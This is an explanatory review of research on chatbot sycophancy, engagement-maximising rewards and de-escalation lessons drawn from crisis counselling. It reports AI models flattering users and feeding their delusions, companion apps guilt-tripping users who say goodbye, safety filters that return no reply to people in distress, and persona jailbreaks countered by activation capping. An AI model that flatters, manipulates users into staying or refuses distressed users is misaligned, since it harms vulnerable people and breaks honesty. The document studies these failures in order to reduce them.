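An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, showed what can happen when users supply some of the ratings. The updated model flattered people, and OpenAI found that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April and saw by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Staff changed its standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

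The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including the new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also acknowledged that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies.

A useful extra signal, such as users' clicks, can make training favour flattery even when most of the reward comes from a signal that favours honesty. In an invented example, an honest reply scores 0.7 on the primary signal and 0.4 on clicks, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. Training on the primary signal alone would favour the honest reply. If clicks make up 30% of the reward, the honest reply scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.61 and the flattering reply scores 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.62, so training would favour the flattering one.

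OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The new version did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead, which it later called the wrong decision. Joan would have given a thumbs-up to responses that were harming her, and a trial that relies on whether users like a model is poorly suited to finding that kind of harm.

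OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the episode, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily instead. That should catch flattery that people tire of after a week, but it would be slower to catch a delusional spiral, because a user in one may stay delighted with the chatbot for weeks.

The same trials may also lead to longer conversations. When OpenAI compares versions of a model on small groups of users, it looks at clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A company that repeatedly releases whichever version people use more will tend to select models that people keep using, even if no training reward is based on use. This is an inference, since OpenAI does not say how much patterns of use count in its decisions.

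The episode is good evidence that immediate user ratings can push a model towards agreement, but weaker evidence that they make conversations longer, because OpenAI published no figures on length. It relates to Joan's case through the feedback loop, in which agreement gives her a reason to send the next message.

### Rewarding people for writing back

At least one company has directly rewarded replies that keep a conversation going. Chai is an app in which people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai chose its chatbot's replies to keep users engaged and bring them back. The chatbot was a version of the openly available GPT-J model, trained further on novels and other literature. It is primitive by today's standards, so the work is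 mainly of historical interest, but the paper is unusually open about the goal of engagement.

Paying people to rate replies was slow and expensive, so the team took its labels from what users did. In each conversation, they marked the last *K* replies as unengaging and all the earlier ones as engaging. When *K* is 1, a reply gets a 1 if the user writes back and a 0 if not. The team trained a second, smaller model to predict this label from the recent conversation. At each turn the chatbot drafted several replies, usually four, and the app sent the one with the highest predicted score. The team did not retrain the chatbot itself as part of this method, but planned to do that later.

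Under this rule, the reply telling Joan that outsiders sometimes notice what specialists miss would be labeled 1 because she answered it. A reply that persuaded her to go to bed would be labeled 0, and so would one so dull that she closed the app, so the label doesn't show whether a conversation ended because it had done its job or because it had failed.

To test the method, the team randomly assigned users to the chatbot with or without the second model. The most successful tests lengthened conversations by up to 70%. One version trained on 24 million examples lengthened them by about 50%, and each tenfold increase in examples added roughly 11 percentage points. A separate 30-day experiment with new users compared three labels, each measured against the chatbot alone.

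| Label the second model learned to predict | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes back | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Training that rewarded replies people answered led to the longest conversations, but training that rewarded replies people did not ask to replace led to twice as large an increase in returning users. So longer conversations and returning users are partly separate goals, and a company can pursue the second without making conversations much longer.

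Irvine and colleagues also trained the second model on users' star ratings. This lengthened conversations by about 1% to 10%, much less than rewarding continuation did. The comparison is rough because the tests ran separately and 84% of ratings were already the maximum, which left little to learn from. Still, it suggests that rewarding continuation directly lengthens conversations more than training on ratings alone. Irvine and colleagues treat longer conversations as a sign that people were enjoying themselves, and they did not measure whether people were better off.

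### When the user says goodbye

A user who says goodbye gives the chatbot an easy opportunity to stop. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how companion apps respond to goodbyes. They first checked logs from three chatbots to see whether people say goodbye, and found farewells in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations. Longer conversations were more likely to contain one.

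They then tested six popular apps with 200 conversations each. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a scripted goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people classified each reply. Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, some hinted at something worth staying for, and others claimed that the chatbot would be hurt. In some, the character described physically holding the user back.

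| App | Goodbyes that met with emotional manipulation |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, was also the only one that did not sell premium extras at the time. That fits the idea that commercial incentives matter, but one app with a different purpose is weak evidence.

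Chai's place in the table shows why it is risky to infer an app's training methods from its behaviour. Chai's makers had published a paper describing a reward for continuing the conversation, yet their app had the lowest rate of the five. The tests came two years after that paper, and Chai may have changed its methods. The other apps may never have rewarded continuation in training. Their chatbots could be following written instructions, or imitating fiction, in which characters often beg each other to stay. Several of the apps also offer large collections of characters, and a clinging character may be playing the role that someone wrote for it.

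Whatever their origin, these replies keep people talking. In an experiment, 1,161 people each talked for 15 minutes with a chatbot built for the study and then sent a goodbye. The chatbot answered with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random. After the polite farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When the chatbot said it had one more thing to say before they left, they sent an average of 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The averages for the other four manipulative replies were between 0.93 and 1.59 messages.

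Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger contributed under all five tactics. Enjoyment did not explain the extra messages. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued, and in about three quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to go. Many stayed out of politeness. After a character grabbed their arm, one participant offered to come back after eight in the evening.

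These results weaken the Chai method's central assumption that people keep writing because they are enjoying themselves. A further experiment by De Freitas and colleagues suggests that companies would want to limit their use of these tactics, because the tactics made people feel manipulated and more inclined to abandon the app.

### Hooks in general-purpose assistants

A general assistant like Joan's would be unlikely to grab her by the arm, but such assistants have milder ways of keeping a conversation going. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an engagement hook as anything a chatbot does, without being asked, to prolong a chat, bring the user back later or make them emotionally dependent on it. Examples include hinting at information while holding it back, telling the user to try something and report back, and adding an affectionate sign-off to a factual answer.

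The benchmark consists of 969 opening messages. About a third are messages that people sent to ChatGPT, and the rest are rewritten versions of real ones. The researchers published it in May 2026 with results for 22 models and have since extended the results to 26. For each message, they check replies only for faults that an earlier model had shown when answering it. The messages are therefore likely to draw out a hook, and the rate in everyday use would be lower than the benchmark's.

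Even on these messages, the measured rate depends heavily on which model judges the replies. Claude Opus 4.6, the main judge, found engagement hooks in 49.3% of the replies tested for them. GPT-5.4, using the same rubric on the same replies, found them in 79.3%. The lower figure is more credible because Claude agreed more often with human annotators. On a sample of 20 replies, two annotators agreed with each other about hooks 95% of the time, while Claude agreed with them 82.5% of the time and GPT-5.4 57.5%. Small changes in a user's wording also reversed the verdict on hooks in 14 of 36 comparisons, more than for any other fault.

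Engagement hooks become more prominent after the first reply. The researchers searched real ChatGPT conversations of two to five turns for cases where faults appeared only after the first reply. Of the 273 faults they confirmed, 126 were hooks, nearly twice as many as the next most common fault, flattery. Joan's chatbot did something similar when it kept offering new reasons to develop a theory she had mentioned only in passing.

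The definition of a hook is broad, and not every hook does harm. "I'm here whenever you need me" counts as one, though it may comfort a distressed person. Huang and colleagues present the faults as possible precursors of harm and do not claim that a single such reply hurts anyone.

On engagement hooks, the best and worst of the 26 models were more than 50 percentage points apart, with xAI's Grok-4.7 doing best. All 26 use the chat format, so the format cannot explain a gap that wide. Developers' training choices probably explain much of it, which means developers can reduce hooks without abandoning the format.

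### What companies say they aim for

OpenAI has denied that it tries to keep people talking. According to its post *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), the company did not measure success by time spent or clicks, and cared more about whether people left having done what they came for. It said it also paid attention to whether users returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product was useful enough to come back to.

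The two statements are compatible. Chai's results show that a change can bring many more people back while barely lengthening their conversations, and someone who gets a quick, correct answer has a good reason to return. But a company can't use the number of returning users to distinguish that person from Joan, who would return every night to talk about new earthquakes. A company that judges its models by how many users return needs another measure to find out why they do.

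A company's stated aim also does not determine what its training rewards. None of the other causes depends on anyone wanting long conversations. In the example with the summary and the closing message, a developer who sincerely hoped Joan would log off and sleep would still have trained the model to carry on.

### Training on whole conversations

Some researchers have tried to make training look further ahead. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) starts from the complaint that models trained on single replies answer too hastily and fail to find out what the user wants. During training, the method takes a candidate reply and has a simulated user continue the conversation from there, several times over. It scores each continuation and gives the reply their average:

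reward for a reply = average over simulated continuations of (task result + quality of interaction − cost of length)

Under this method, a clarifying question that may look unhelpful by itself can earn a high reward if it leads to a better document five turns later. In a study with 201 people, users were more satisfied with the trained model and spent about 10% less time.

So training on whole conversations can make them shorter, because this method counts the result once, however many turns it took, and penalizes length. Chai's label was also based on what the user did after the reply, but it made conversations longer because the goal was to get the next message. Looking further ahead strengthens the bias towards continuing if the score adds up ratings or counts messages, but weakens it if the score depends on the outcome and penalizes unnecessary turns.

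Joan's case shows why a penalty for length is not enough. In her tenth message, she wants a resignation letter. If a simulated Joan had the same goal, the score would reward a good letter and the length penalty would favour writing it quickly. This could produce a chatbot that helps her resign in one turn instead of three. The score would favour a reply that sends her to bed only if it included the harm term *h* from the stopping condition, and that term is the hardest part to measure.

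Most of the harm happens outside the chat. The developer does not see whether Joan slept, resigned or drove to the coast. A model judge could estimate the harm from the transcript, but two capable judges differed by 30 percentage points on something as visible as an engagement hook. Asking users later would help in some cases, though a person who still believes in the theory may report that the chatbot changed their life for the better. When harm comes to light after 200 messages, the developer has to work out which replies contributed to it, because penalising them all equally would also penalise the one that told Joan to rest.

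The model also cannot learn what a good ending looks like from a simulated user that never gets tired and never leaves.

Even if training measured harm perfectly, a model would not learn to end conversations unless the training software let it end them.

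## How do crisis counselors calm, limit and close a conversation?

Crisis counselors learn to end conversations as part of their job, and their services have written guidance on how to do it. In the United States, people in distress can call, text or chat with the 988 Lifeline, a national service staffed by local crisis centers. Its *Responding to Abusive Behavior During 988 Conversations* (2020, revised February 2024) describes two opposite mistakes. Some counselors endure an abusive call for a long time in the hope of making progress. Others take the caller for a prankster and hang up too early.

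The advice on ending conversations is mostly about people who abuse the counselor or misuse the line. Joan has done neither, so the advice on calming and questioning matters more in her case.

### From listening to hanging up

No single guide lists every step in order, but together they describe a sequence. Suppose Paul calls late at night, shouting and swearing because his roommate is moving out. The counselor lets him talk without interrupting. She then reflects, which means restating what he told her and the feeling behind it in her own words. *Responding to Angry Expressions During Crisis Conversations* (2023), also written for 988 counselors, has a sample reply for a caller like Paul, in which the counselor suggests that he felt hurt and rejected and worried about being alone. If she is right, they can talk about those feelings instead of the roommate.

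She also tells him that his feeling is understandable. She doesn't argue with him, correct him or tell him to calm down. If he accuses her of not listening, she can admit that she misunderstood. She waits before offering help, because angry people often want someone to hear them first.

At some point the counselor has to ask about danger, and 988 Lifeline tells counselors to do so directly. She asks whether there is an emergency right now, whether the caller is thinking of suicide, whether he has done anything today to harm himself, and whether he is thinking of harming anyone else. His answers also affect what she can do later, since hanging up on a rude caller is much more dangerous if he has taken an overdose.

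She then says what the line can offer, such as a referral, a visit from a mobile crisis team where appropriate, or emergency help through 911.

If Paul now starts insulting her, she names the behaviour, sets a limit, and then warns him that she will have to end the call "if we cannot communicate in a productive way". The British Red Cross's *Abusive callers* recommends a similar progression for its helplines. The operator first challenges the caller tentatively, asks whether there is anything else they would like to talk about, and becomes more direct if the abuse continues. Finally, the operator says "I'm going to put the phone down now" and must then hang up. Staying on the line after saying this gives a mixed message, and the calls will probably continue.

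A good closing also invites the person to return. When a call is an obvious prank, 988 counselors end it firmly but invite the caller to get in touch if they ever need a crisis service, because a prank caller may later be in crisis. Lincolnshire Partnership NHS Foundation Trust's *Talking to someone with Delusions, Unusual Beliefs or Hallucinations* suggests telling a person who doesn't want to talk that "I'll be here if you want to talk later". From a chatbot, the same words could be an engagement hook. Joan's chatbot, for example, would be inviting her back to the theory rather than offering help.

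After the center hangs up, a supervisor can call Paul back, or step into a text conversation, to explain what the center will do if the abuse continues. In severe cases the center can involve the police. But the organisations that oversee 988 do not allow centers to block or ban anyone. The closest they can come is a recorded message that tells an abusive caller to dial 911 in an emergency. A center may send a caller to this message only after assessing that they are not at risk and working with 988 Lifeline to try everything else.

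### Telling anger from abuse

Whether the counselor should set limits depends on whether Paul is angry or abusive. The 988 guidance on anger contrasts them like this:

| Anger | Abuse |
|---|---|
| Uses strong language in general | Aims strong language at the counselor, or uses slurs against groups of people |
| Shouts about what has happened | Shouts at the counselor about their incompetence |
| Is frustrated with the counselor's skills or a misunderstanding | Blames the counselor for the situation or attacks their character |

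The two columns differ mainly in whom or what the caller targets, and hardly at all in volume or vocabulary. Strong language alone is not a reason to set a limit or end the conversation. Callers sometimes move from one column to the other and back within a minute, which is one reason counselors give a warning before ending the conversation.

An automatic filter can easily get this wrong. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 short conversations about suicide and self-harm, with the user's side written by clinicians and crisis counselors. One model, as its provider served it, returned no text in 34.2% of the conversations with an escalating pattern, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. Rein and colleagues attribute this to safety filters that respond to the wrong signal.

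### People who call again and again

People can also overuse a service without abusing anyone. LifeLine International's *Frequent Caller Management* (2026), a practice guide for crisis lines, cites an Australian study in which frequent callers made 60.1% of all contacts. There is no agreed definition of a frequent caller, though some researchers use 20 or more contacts a month. Some people call after an upsetting event, some because they have no other emotional support, and some because calling has become a habit.

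LifeLine International's guide warns services against cutting off frequent callers, even when lines are busy. These callers are more likely than others to be suicidal, and denying them service as a punishment could harm them. The guide also warns against leaving limits to the discretion of whoever answers the phone. It tells services to keep a separate policy for abusive callers, because their motives and needs are different. It is stricter on abuse than 988 and encourages services to prevent calls meant to harm staff.

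But LifeLine International doesn't recommend unlimited access either, since unmanaged frequent calling can harm the caller too. It describes a model that University of Melbourne researchers proposed, in which a frequent caller gets a dedicated, specially trained worker, set calling times, and better links to family doctors and other services. In each call, the worker focuses on emotional support and a single problem. Workers should also talk openly with callers about how often they call.

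Of the guidance for crisis lines, this comes closest to Joan's case, because the limit is partly for the caller's own good. Set calling times work as a pause, but unlike with a locked text box, the caller knows who will answer and when, and has discussed the arrangement beforehand. The guide offers the model for services to consider but reports no results, so how well it works is uncertain.

### The ten domains of de-escalation

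Hospital staff have a more detailed method for calming people, which the American Association for Emergency Psychiatry developed in Project BETA (Best practices in Evaluation and Treatment of Agitation). *Verbal De-escalation of the Agitated Patient* (Richmond, Berlin and colleagues), the project's 2012 consensus statement, describes the goal as helping patients calm themselves, so that staff can avoid restraints and forced medication. It divides de-escalation into ten domains. The table's last column is an inference about text chat, which the statement does not cover.

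| Domain | What hospital staff do | What could carry over to a text chat |
|---|---|---|
| Respect personal space | Stay two arm's lengths away and leave the exit clear | Little, except letting the user leave freely |
| Do not be provocative | Keep a calm posture and visible hands, and never humiliate the patient | Avoid mockery, capitals and exclamation marks |
| Establish verbal contact | Have one person talk, introduce themselves and explain what will happen | Keep one consistent voice and be clear about what it can do |
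| Be concise | Use short sentences, allow time, and repeat the message | Write short replies with one point each |
| Identify wants and feelings | Ask what the patient hoped for, even if staff can't provide it | Ask the same question |
| Listen closely | Repeat back what the patient means until they agree | Summarise the user's worry without endorsing it |
| Agree, or agree to disagree | Find something true to agree with | Do the same, with more caution |
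| Set clear limits | State the rules respectfully, with reasonable and related consequences | Explain a limit before applying it |
| Offer choices and optimism | Offer realistic options, such as food, a phone call or medication | Offer real alternatives to the harmful plan |
| Debrief | Discuss any forced intervention with the patient and staff afterwards | Explain a pause or an ending when the user returns |

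Clinicians often use these skills in a loop. The clinician listens, finds a way to agree with or validate the patient's position, and then states what they want the patient to do, such as sit down. The patient responds, and the loop starts again. The clinician may have to repeat the request a dozen times or more, and beginners tend to give up too soon. Richmond and colleagues believe this approach often works in less than five minutes.

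Joan's chatbot listens and agrees, but it never asks her to do anything. In a full loop, it might acknowledge that she has worked hard and wants to protect people, then ask her to sleep before she sends the letter. If she objects that Thursday is too close, it would acknowledge her fear and ask again.

The statement lists three ways to agree honestly. A clinician can agree with the truth ("Yes, she has stuck you 3 times", to a patient upset about failed blood tests), with a principle (everyone deserves respect), or with the odds (other people would probably be upset too). All three apply to Joan. Her rule did match seven of nine earthquakes, people do deserve warnings about real dangers, and many people would find such a match exciting.

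Richmond and colleagues advise agreeing with the patient as much as possible, but this is risky for a chatbot. In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, selective true statements were enough to cause delusional spirals. Selective agreement in an emergency room lasts a few minutes and leads up to a request, but over several hundred messages with no request at the end, it becomes another form of sycophancy.

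### How strong is the evidence?

Richmond and colleagues acknowledged finding few studies of verbal de-escalation, and that those contained little information about specific techniques or how well they worked. They based their guidelines on that literature and their own consensus.

More studies have appeared since, but most cannot show cause and effect. *Verbal de-escalation techniques for the prevention and management of workplace violence* (Seiyad, Nimako and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 publications from health care. Most of the evidence was observational or compared staff before and after training. The publications differed too much in methods and outcomes to combine their results. None suggested that de-escalation does harm when staff use it appropriately, although aggressive limit-setting on its own may make a patient's behaviour worse.

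Staff often reported feeling more knowledgeable and confident after training, but confidence may be a poor guide to results. Practice with simulated patients raised confidence more consistently than it improved measured performance. Training on hospital wards was associated with fewer violent incidents but smaller gains in confidence.

The 36 publications also include the Project BETA statement, which reports no trial of its own but received 12 of the 31 citations among them. Many authors who recommend similar techniques may therefore be relying on the same expert opinion. *Alternatives to the Use of Mechanical Restraints in the Management of Agitation*, a 2020 review, likewise found that clinical guidelines preferred verbal de-escalation even though the evidence was of low quality.

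According to *Reducing physical assaults on residents through implementation of project BETA*, the share of junior doctors assaulted by patients in one emergency department fell to 11.3% in the year after BETA training began. Five years later, it was slightly higher than before the training. The in-person sessions had stopped after the pandemic, when the staff who organised them left. This would fit with the training working only while it continued, but much else changed in hospitals over those years.

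Even good evidence of this kind would only partly apply to Joan. The studies are mainly about aggression towards staff in face-to-face care, and she isn't aggressive. De-escalation could succeed by their measures and leave her calm but still convinced that an earthquake will strike on Thursday. Seiyad and colleagues also note that people with severe agitation, intoxication or psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) may be unable to take in what staff tell them.

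### Talking with someone who holds a delusion

For patients with delusions, clinicians advise against both confirming the belief and attacking it. Rethink Mental Illness' *Should you argue with someone's delusions?*, written for the public, explains that arguing can make a person feel threatened or convince them that whoever is arguing with them is part of a conspiracy. Agreeing can reinforce the delusion. First-aid guidance from the Mental Health Commission of Canada similarly advises against dismissing the belief, arguing about it or inflaming the person's paranoia.

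The Hospitalist's *Interviewing a patient experiencing psychosis*, by three psychiatrists, recommends starting with neutral questions, such as what the person noticed that led them to the belief. The clinician responds to the emotion ("That sounds frightening") without accepting the explanation. Once the patient trusts the clinician, they may be able to look at discrepancies together. With Joan, a neutral question such as "How many rules did you try before this one?" could help a good deal, because she is less likely to hear it as an accusation and may see the problem from her own answer.

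González-Rodríguez and Seeman (2020), in *Addressing Delusions in Women and Men with Delusional Disorder*, consider it futile to argue about whether a delusion is true, but they do not want clinicians to pretend to agree. If a patient accuses the nurses of stealing, a clinician can sympathise with how terrible it is to lose something without agreeing that a nurse took it. If a patient asks "Do you believe me?", a clinician can reply that they certainly see the patient's distress.

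They also advise finding out what the belief does for the person. One of their patients was convinced that someone loved her, and when medication made her realise that this was untrue, she attempted suicide. Joan's theory may be giving her a sense of purpose, so a chatbot that persuades her to drop it at four in the morning should not assume that the danger has passed. Clinicians also need to know whether a patient will act on a delusion, so tonight the letter and the drive to the coast matter more than whether Joan is right about prime numbers.

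Clinicians do not always follow this advice. *How do psychiatrists address delusions in first meetings in acute care?* analysed recordings of five psychiatrists meeting 14 patients and found 296 passages about delusions. The psychiatrists asked about the content of the belief in 127 of these, challenged it or explored other explanations in 117, and identified the patient's emotions in only 24. González-Rodríguez and Seeman, who discuss the same study, report that challenges often made patients defensive. Some clinicians avoid the subject instead. According to *The Effect of an Educating versus Normalizing Approach on Treatment Motivation* (2013), many patients try to talk about their beliefs, but psychiatrists evade their questions, partly because they fear making the delusion worse.

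The evidence for the recommended approach is thin. González-Rodríguez and Seeman write that only experience with individual patients and families supports it. The first-aid guidelines are based on a structured survey of opinion. In *Offering mental health first aid to a person experiencing psychosis*, Cottrill, Bond and colleagues (2021) asked professionals, patients and carers to rate 515 pieces of advice over three rounds, and kept the 325 that at least 80% of both the professionals and the people with personal experience considered important. Fifty-nine people completed all three rounds. The survey is a reasonable way to find out what advice experienced people agree on, but it can't show that the advice is right.

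The advice against arguing applies to beliefs that no longer respond to evidence, and Joan held hers loosely at first. After her third message, a plain explanation of why made-up rules often seem to fit would probably have been kind and effective. By her tenth, the same explanation may sound like an attack. A chatbot can't diagnose her, but it can notice whether she still considers objections or has begun to treat each one as further proof.

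### What a model can and cannot borrow

A counselor who ends a call is usually protecting staff from abuse or freeing the line for someone else. Neither reason applies much to a chatbot, which doesn't get tired and can talk with other users at the same time. Leaving aside any interests the model itself may have, a chatbot needs to justify ending a conversation by the effect on the user or on other people. It can also be more patient than any counselor, and could ask Joan to go to bed for the thirtieth time as gently as the first.

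The same stamina removes the safeguard of limited time. A crisis counselor's shift ends, and other callers are waiting. No counselor would have ten hours to develop an earthquake theory with Joan, but her chatbot would keep answering all night.

Counselors can also turn to other people. A supervisor who takes over a conversation has not spent the past hour in it and may see at once that it has gone wrong. Joan's chatbot can rely only on its own context. A company could have a person or a second model review the conversation, but the chatbot cannot arrange this unless the product supports it.

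Ending a conversation is also less final for a counselor, who has asked about danger and can arrange a follow-up call or send help. These options make it easier to avoid abandoning the person, which professional rules forbid. A chatbot that closes the conversation usually can't find out what happened next.

Hospitals order their responses to agitated patients from least to most coercive. *The Management of Psychomotor Agitation Associated with Schizophrenia or Bipolar Disorder* (Pompili, Ducci and colleagues, 2021) recommends this approach, with physical restraint as a last resort. It is an imperfect guide for a chatbot moving from redirecting to pausing to ending a conversation, because ending a chat leaves the user alone, while restraint, whatever its harms, keeps the patient close to people who can help.

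*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to chatbots in a crisis. Many had no access to a mental health professional or were afraid of burdening other people. The 16 mental health experts interviewed for the paper considered human connection essential in a crisis, so it recommends that chatbots act as a bridge to other people. If a chatbot ends the conversation suddenly, someone who chose it to avoid burdening others could take this as proof that they are a burden.

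Current models seem better at sounding kind than at calming people. In the *DistressBench* tests, clinicians wrote criteria for each conversation and three model judges decided whether the last reply met them. The median model met 85.2% of the criteria for compassion but only 46.0% of those for de-escalation. The best model on de-escalation met 74.6%, so current systems can do much better than the median. That model also wrote the longest replies, with a median of 747 words, and longer replies tended to score higher. Project BETA recommends using short sentences and giving the person time to absorb them, so a reply that satisfies the judges could be too long for an agitated person to read. Most of the conversations had three or fewer messages from the user, so the tests don't measure how a model would do after a whole night with Joan.

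The biggest difference between a crisis counselor's situation and a chatbot's is that the chatbot may have caused the problem. Project BETA warns clinicians not to provoke an agitated patient, but it doesn't cover a clinician who has spent hours helping to build the patient's delusion. *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, a 2025 commentary, calls colluding with delusions clinically inappropriate and argues that chatbots often do it. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (2026) describes a man who talked at length with a chatbot to make sense of a psychedelic experience. The chatbot presented his symptoms as part of a spiritual awakening, and that idea became a large part of his delusion. This is a single case, and drugs were involved, so it doesn't show that he would have stayed well without the chatbot.

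A clinician meeting Joan for the first time could stay neutral about her theory. Her chatbot has already agreed with it, and if it now became neutral and asked only about her feelings, she could reasonably assume that it still agreed, so it has to withdraw its earlier claims. It can do this without arguing with her, because it would be correcting its own mistake, much as a 988 counselor admits misunderstanding a caller. "I was wrong to call that result striking" is easier to hear than "you are wrong". No clinical study has tested whether such a correction works with someone as convinced as Joan.

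Developers could try to teach these skills by example. *CARE* (2026) trained a model on complete conversations from Sahar, a suicide-prevention chatline for Arabic and Hebrew speakers, so that it could learn how counselors use supportive language over time. Such conversations should also show people ending a difficult exchange, which ordinary training dialogues often lack. But they probably contain very few examples of a counselor taking back a theory the counselor had helped the caller invent.

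## How can a model redirect a conversation that is going wrong?

To redirect Joan, her chatbot would have to notice where the conversation is heading, change how it replies and, if she is in danger, pass her to a person who can help. It could do one of these things and fail at another. For example, it might recognise that she is unwell but still write the resignation letter, or talk her out of the letter but not put her in touch with anyone who can help.

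### Noticing where a conversation is heading

Most of Joan's messages look ordinary one at a time, so a chatbot has to connect them. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes two ways to do this. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to consider warning signs from earlier in a conversation when handling later requests. For signs that appeared in a different conversation, OpenAI built safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier messages that may matter for safety.

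A model trained for safety reasoning writes these notes. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time, separate from the memory that personalises its replies, and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Suppose a man writes on Monday that he wants to hurt a former colleague. On Thursday, in a new chat, he asks when a certain office building closes. ChatGPT would have a reason for caution only if it had a note from Monday.

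The work covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others. Joan has mentioned none of these, so her two nights without sleep and her prediction for Thursday might never lead to a note.

OpenAI tested the changes on conversations that imitated high-risk situations. It reports that in long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Safety summaries are meant for risks that emerge across separate conversations. In tests of those risks, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

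The company did not publish the original rates, so outsiders can't tell how often the updated model still fails. "Improved by 50%" could mean that the share of safe replies grew by half. That share could have risen from 60% to 90%, or only from 20% to 30%, which would leave the model failing in most dangerous conversations. The phrase could also mean a rise of 50 percentage points, or half as many failures.

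The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score matters more, because a mistaken summary could make ChatGPT overly cautious with someone who has done nothing to warrant it. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries. OpenAI did not report how often a summary led ChatGPT to treat a harmless request as dangerous.

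In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) tried a simpler method. At every turn, they gave the model a score from 0 to 1 for how delusional the user's latest message sounded. The score came from a classifier they trained on Reddit posts, half from forums about experiences such as paranoia and feelings of unreality, and half from forums on subjects such as cooking and engineering.

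A small version of GPT-5 then imitated individual Reddit users, using five posts from each, in 34-turn conversations with three other models. Scores rose steadily when the simulated users were based on people who posted often in the first group of forums, but fell when the model could see the score.

| Model | Average change in score per turn, without the score in the prompt | With the score in the prompt |
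|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.021 | −0.019 |
| Llama-8B | +0.018 | −0.019 |
| Qwen-8B | +0.020 | −0.017 |

This is a large effect for a change that needs no retraining, but the same score was used as both the warning and the measure of success. The classifier learned to tell one group of forums from another, so it partly detects subject matter. A chatbot that steered worried users to an unrelated topic, such as recipes, would lower the score without changing their beliefs. The simulated user is also a language model, and may follow a change of tone more readily than a person would.

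Shimgekar and colleagues ran a check that did not rely on the score. Two people read 100 conversations and judged whether the delusional language was decreasing. The researchers expected a decrease only where the model had seen the score, and the readers' judgements matched this expectation 88% of the time. This supports the finding about language, though it can't show what a real user would have believed afterwards.

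The method could also miss the moment when Joan most needs help, because it scores only the latest message. Her prediction of a major earthquake might score high, but her request for a resignation letter one turn later might look like any other office task.

### Measuring drift inside the model

The warning sign can also come from the chatbot. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that a model was slipping out of the helpful assistant character its developers had trained it to play. They looked in the model's activations, the numbers its layers produce as it writes.

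Researchers had three openly available models answer 240 questions while playing each of 275 characters, among them a consultant, a ghost and a prophet. They averaged the activations for each character and did the same for the model answering as itself. They then subtracted the average of all the characters from the average for the ordinary assistant to get a direction called the Assistant Axis. Any later reply's position along this direction is a single number, which is high when the model behaves like its usual self and falls as it drifts away.

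In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed within their normal range when the user wanted help with code or writing. They drifted out of it when the user discussed emotional problems as in therapy, or pressed the model about its own nature. Drift made harmful answers more likely but did not guarantee them. The angel and demon personas were about equally far from the assistant persona, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

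A reply's position depended mostly on the user's latest message, which explained between 53% and 77% of the variation. This fits awkwardly with Mehta and colleagues' finding that a chatbot's own delusional replies keep influencing it for several turns. But the two studies measured different things, and a model could return to its usual manner while still maintaining an earlier false claim.

To hold a model in character, Lu and colleagues set a minimum position and corrected the activations whenever they fell below it:

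*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

Here *h* is the list of activations at one layer, *v* is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the position of *h* along that axis, and τ is the minimum position allowed. If the position is 7 and the minimum is 5, the last term is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 2, the last term is −3, so the formula adds 3*v*, which raises the position to 5. The researchers call this activation capping. They applied it at 8 of the 64 layers in a Qwen model and 16 of the 80 in a Llama model.

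Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a harmful character, so this result concerns misuse. Without capping, these jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, which suggests that roughly a quarter to a third still worked with capping. Capping did not reduce overall performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence.

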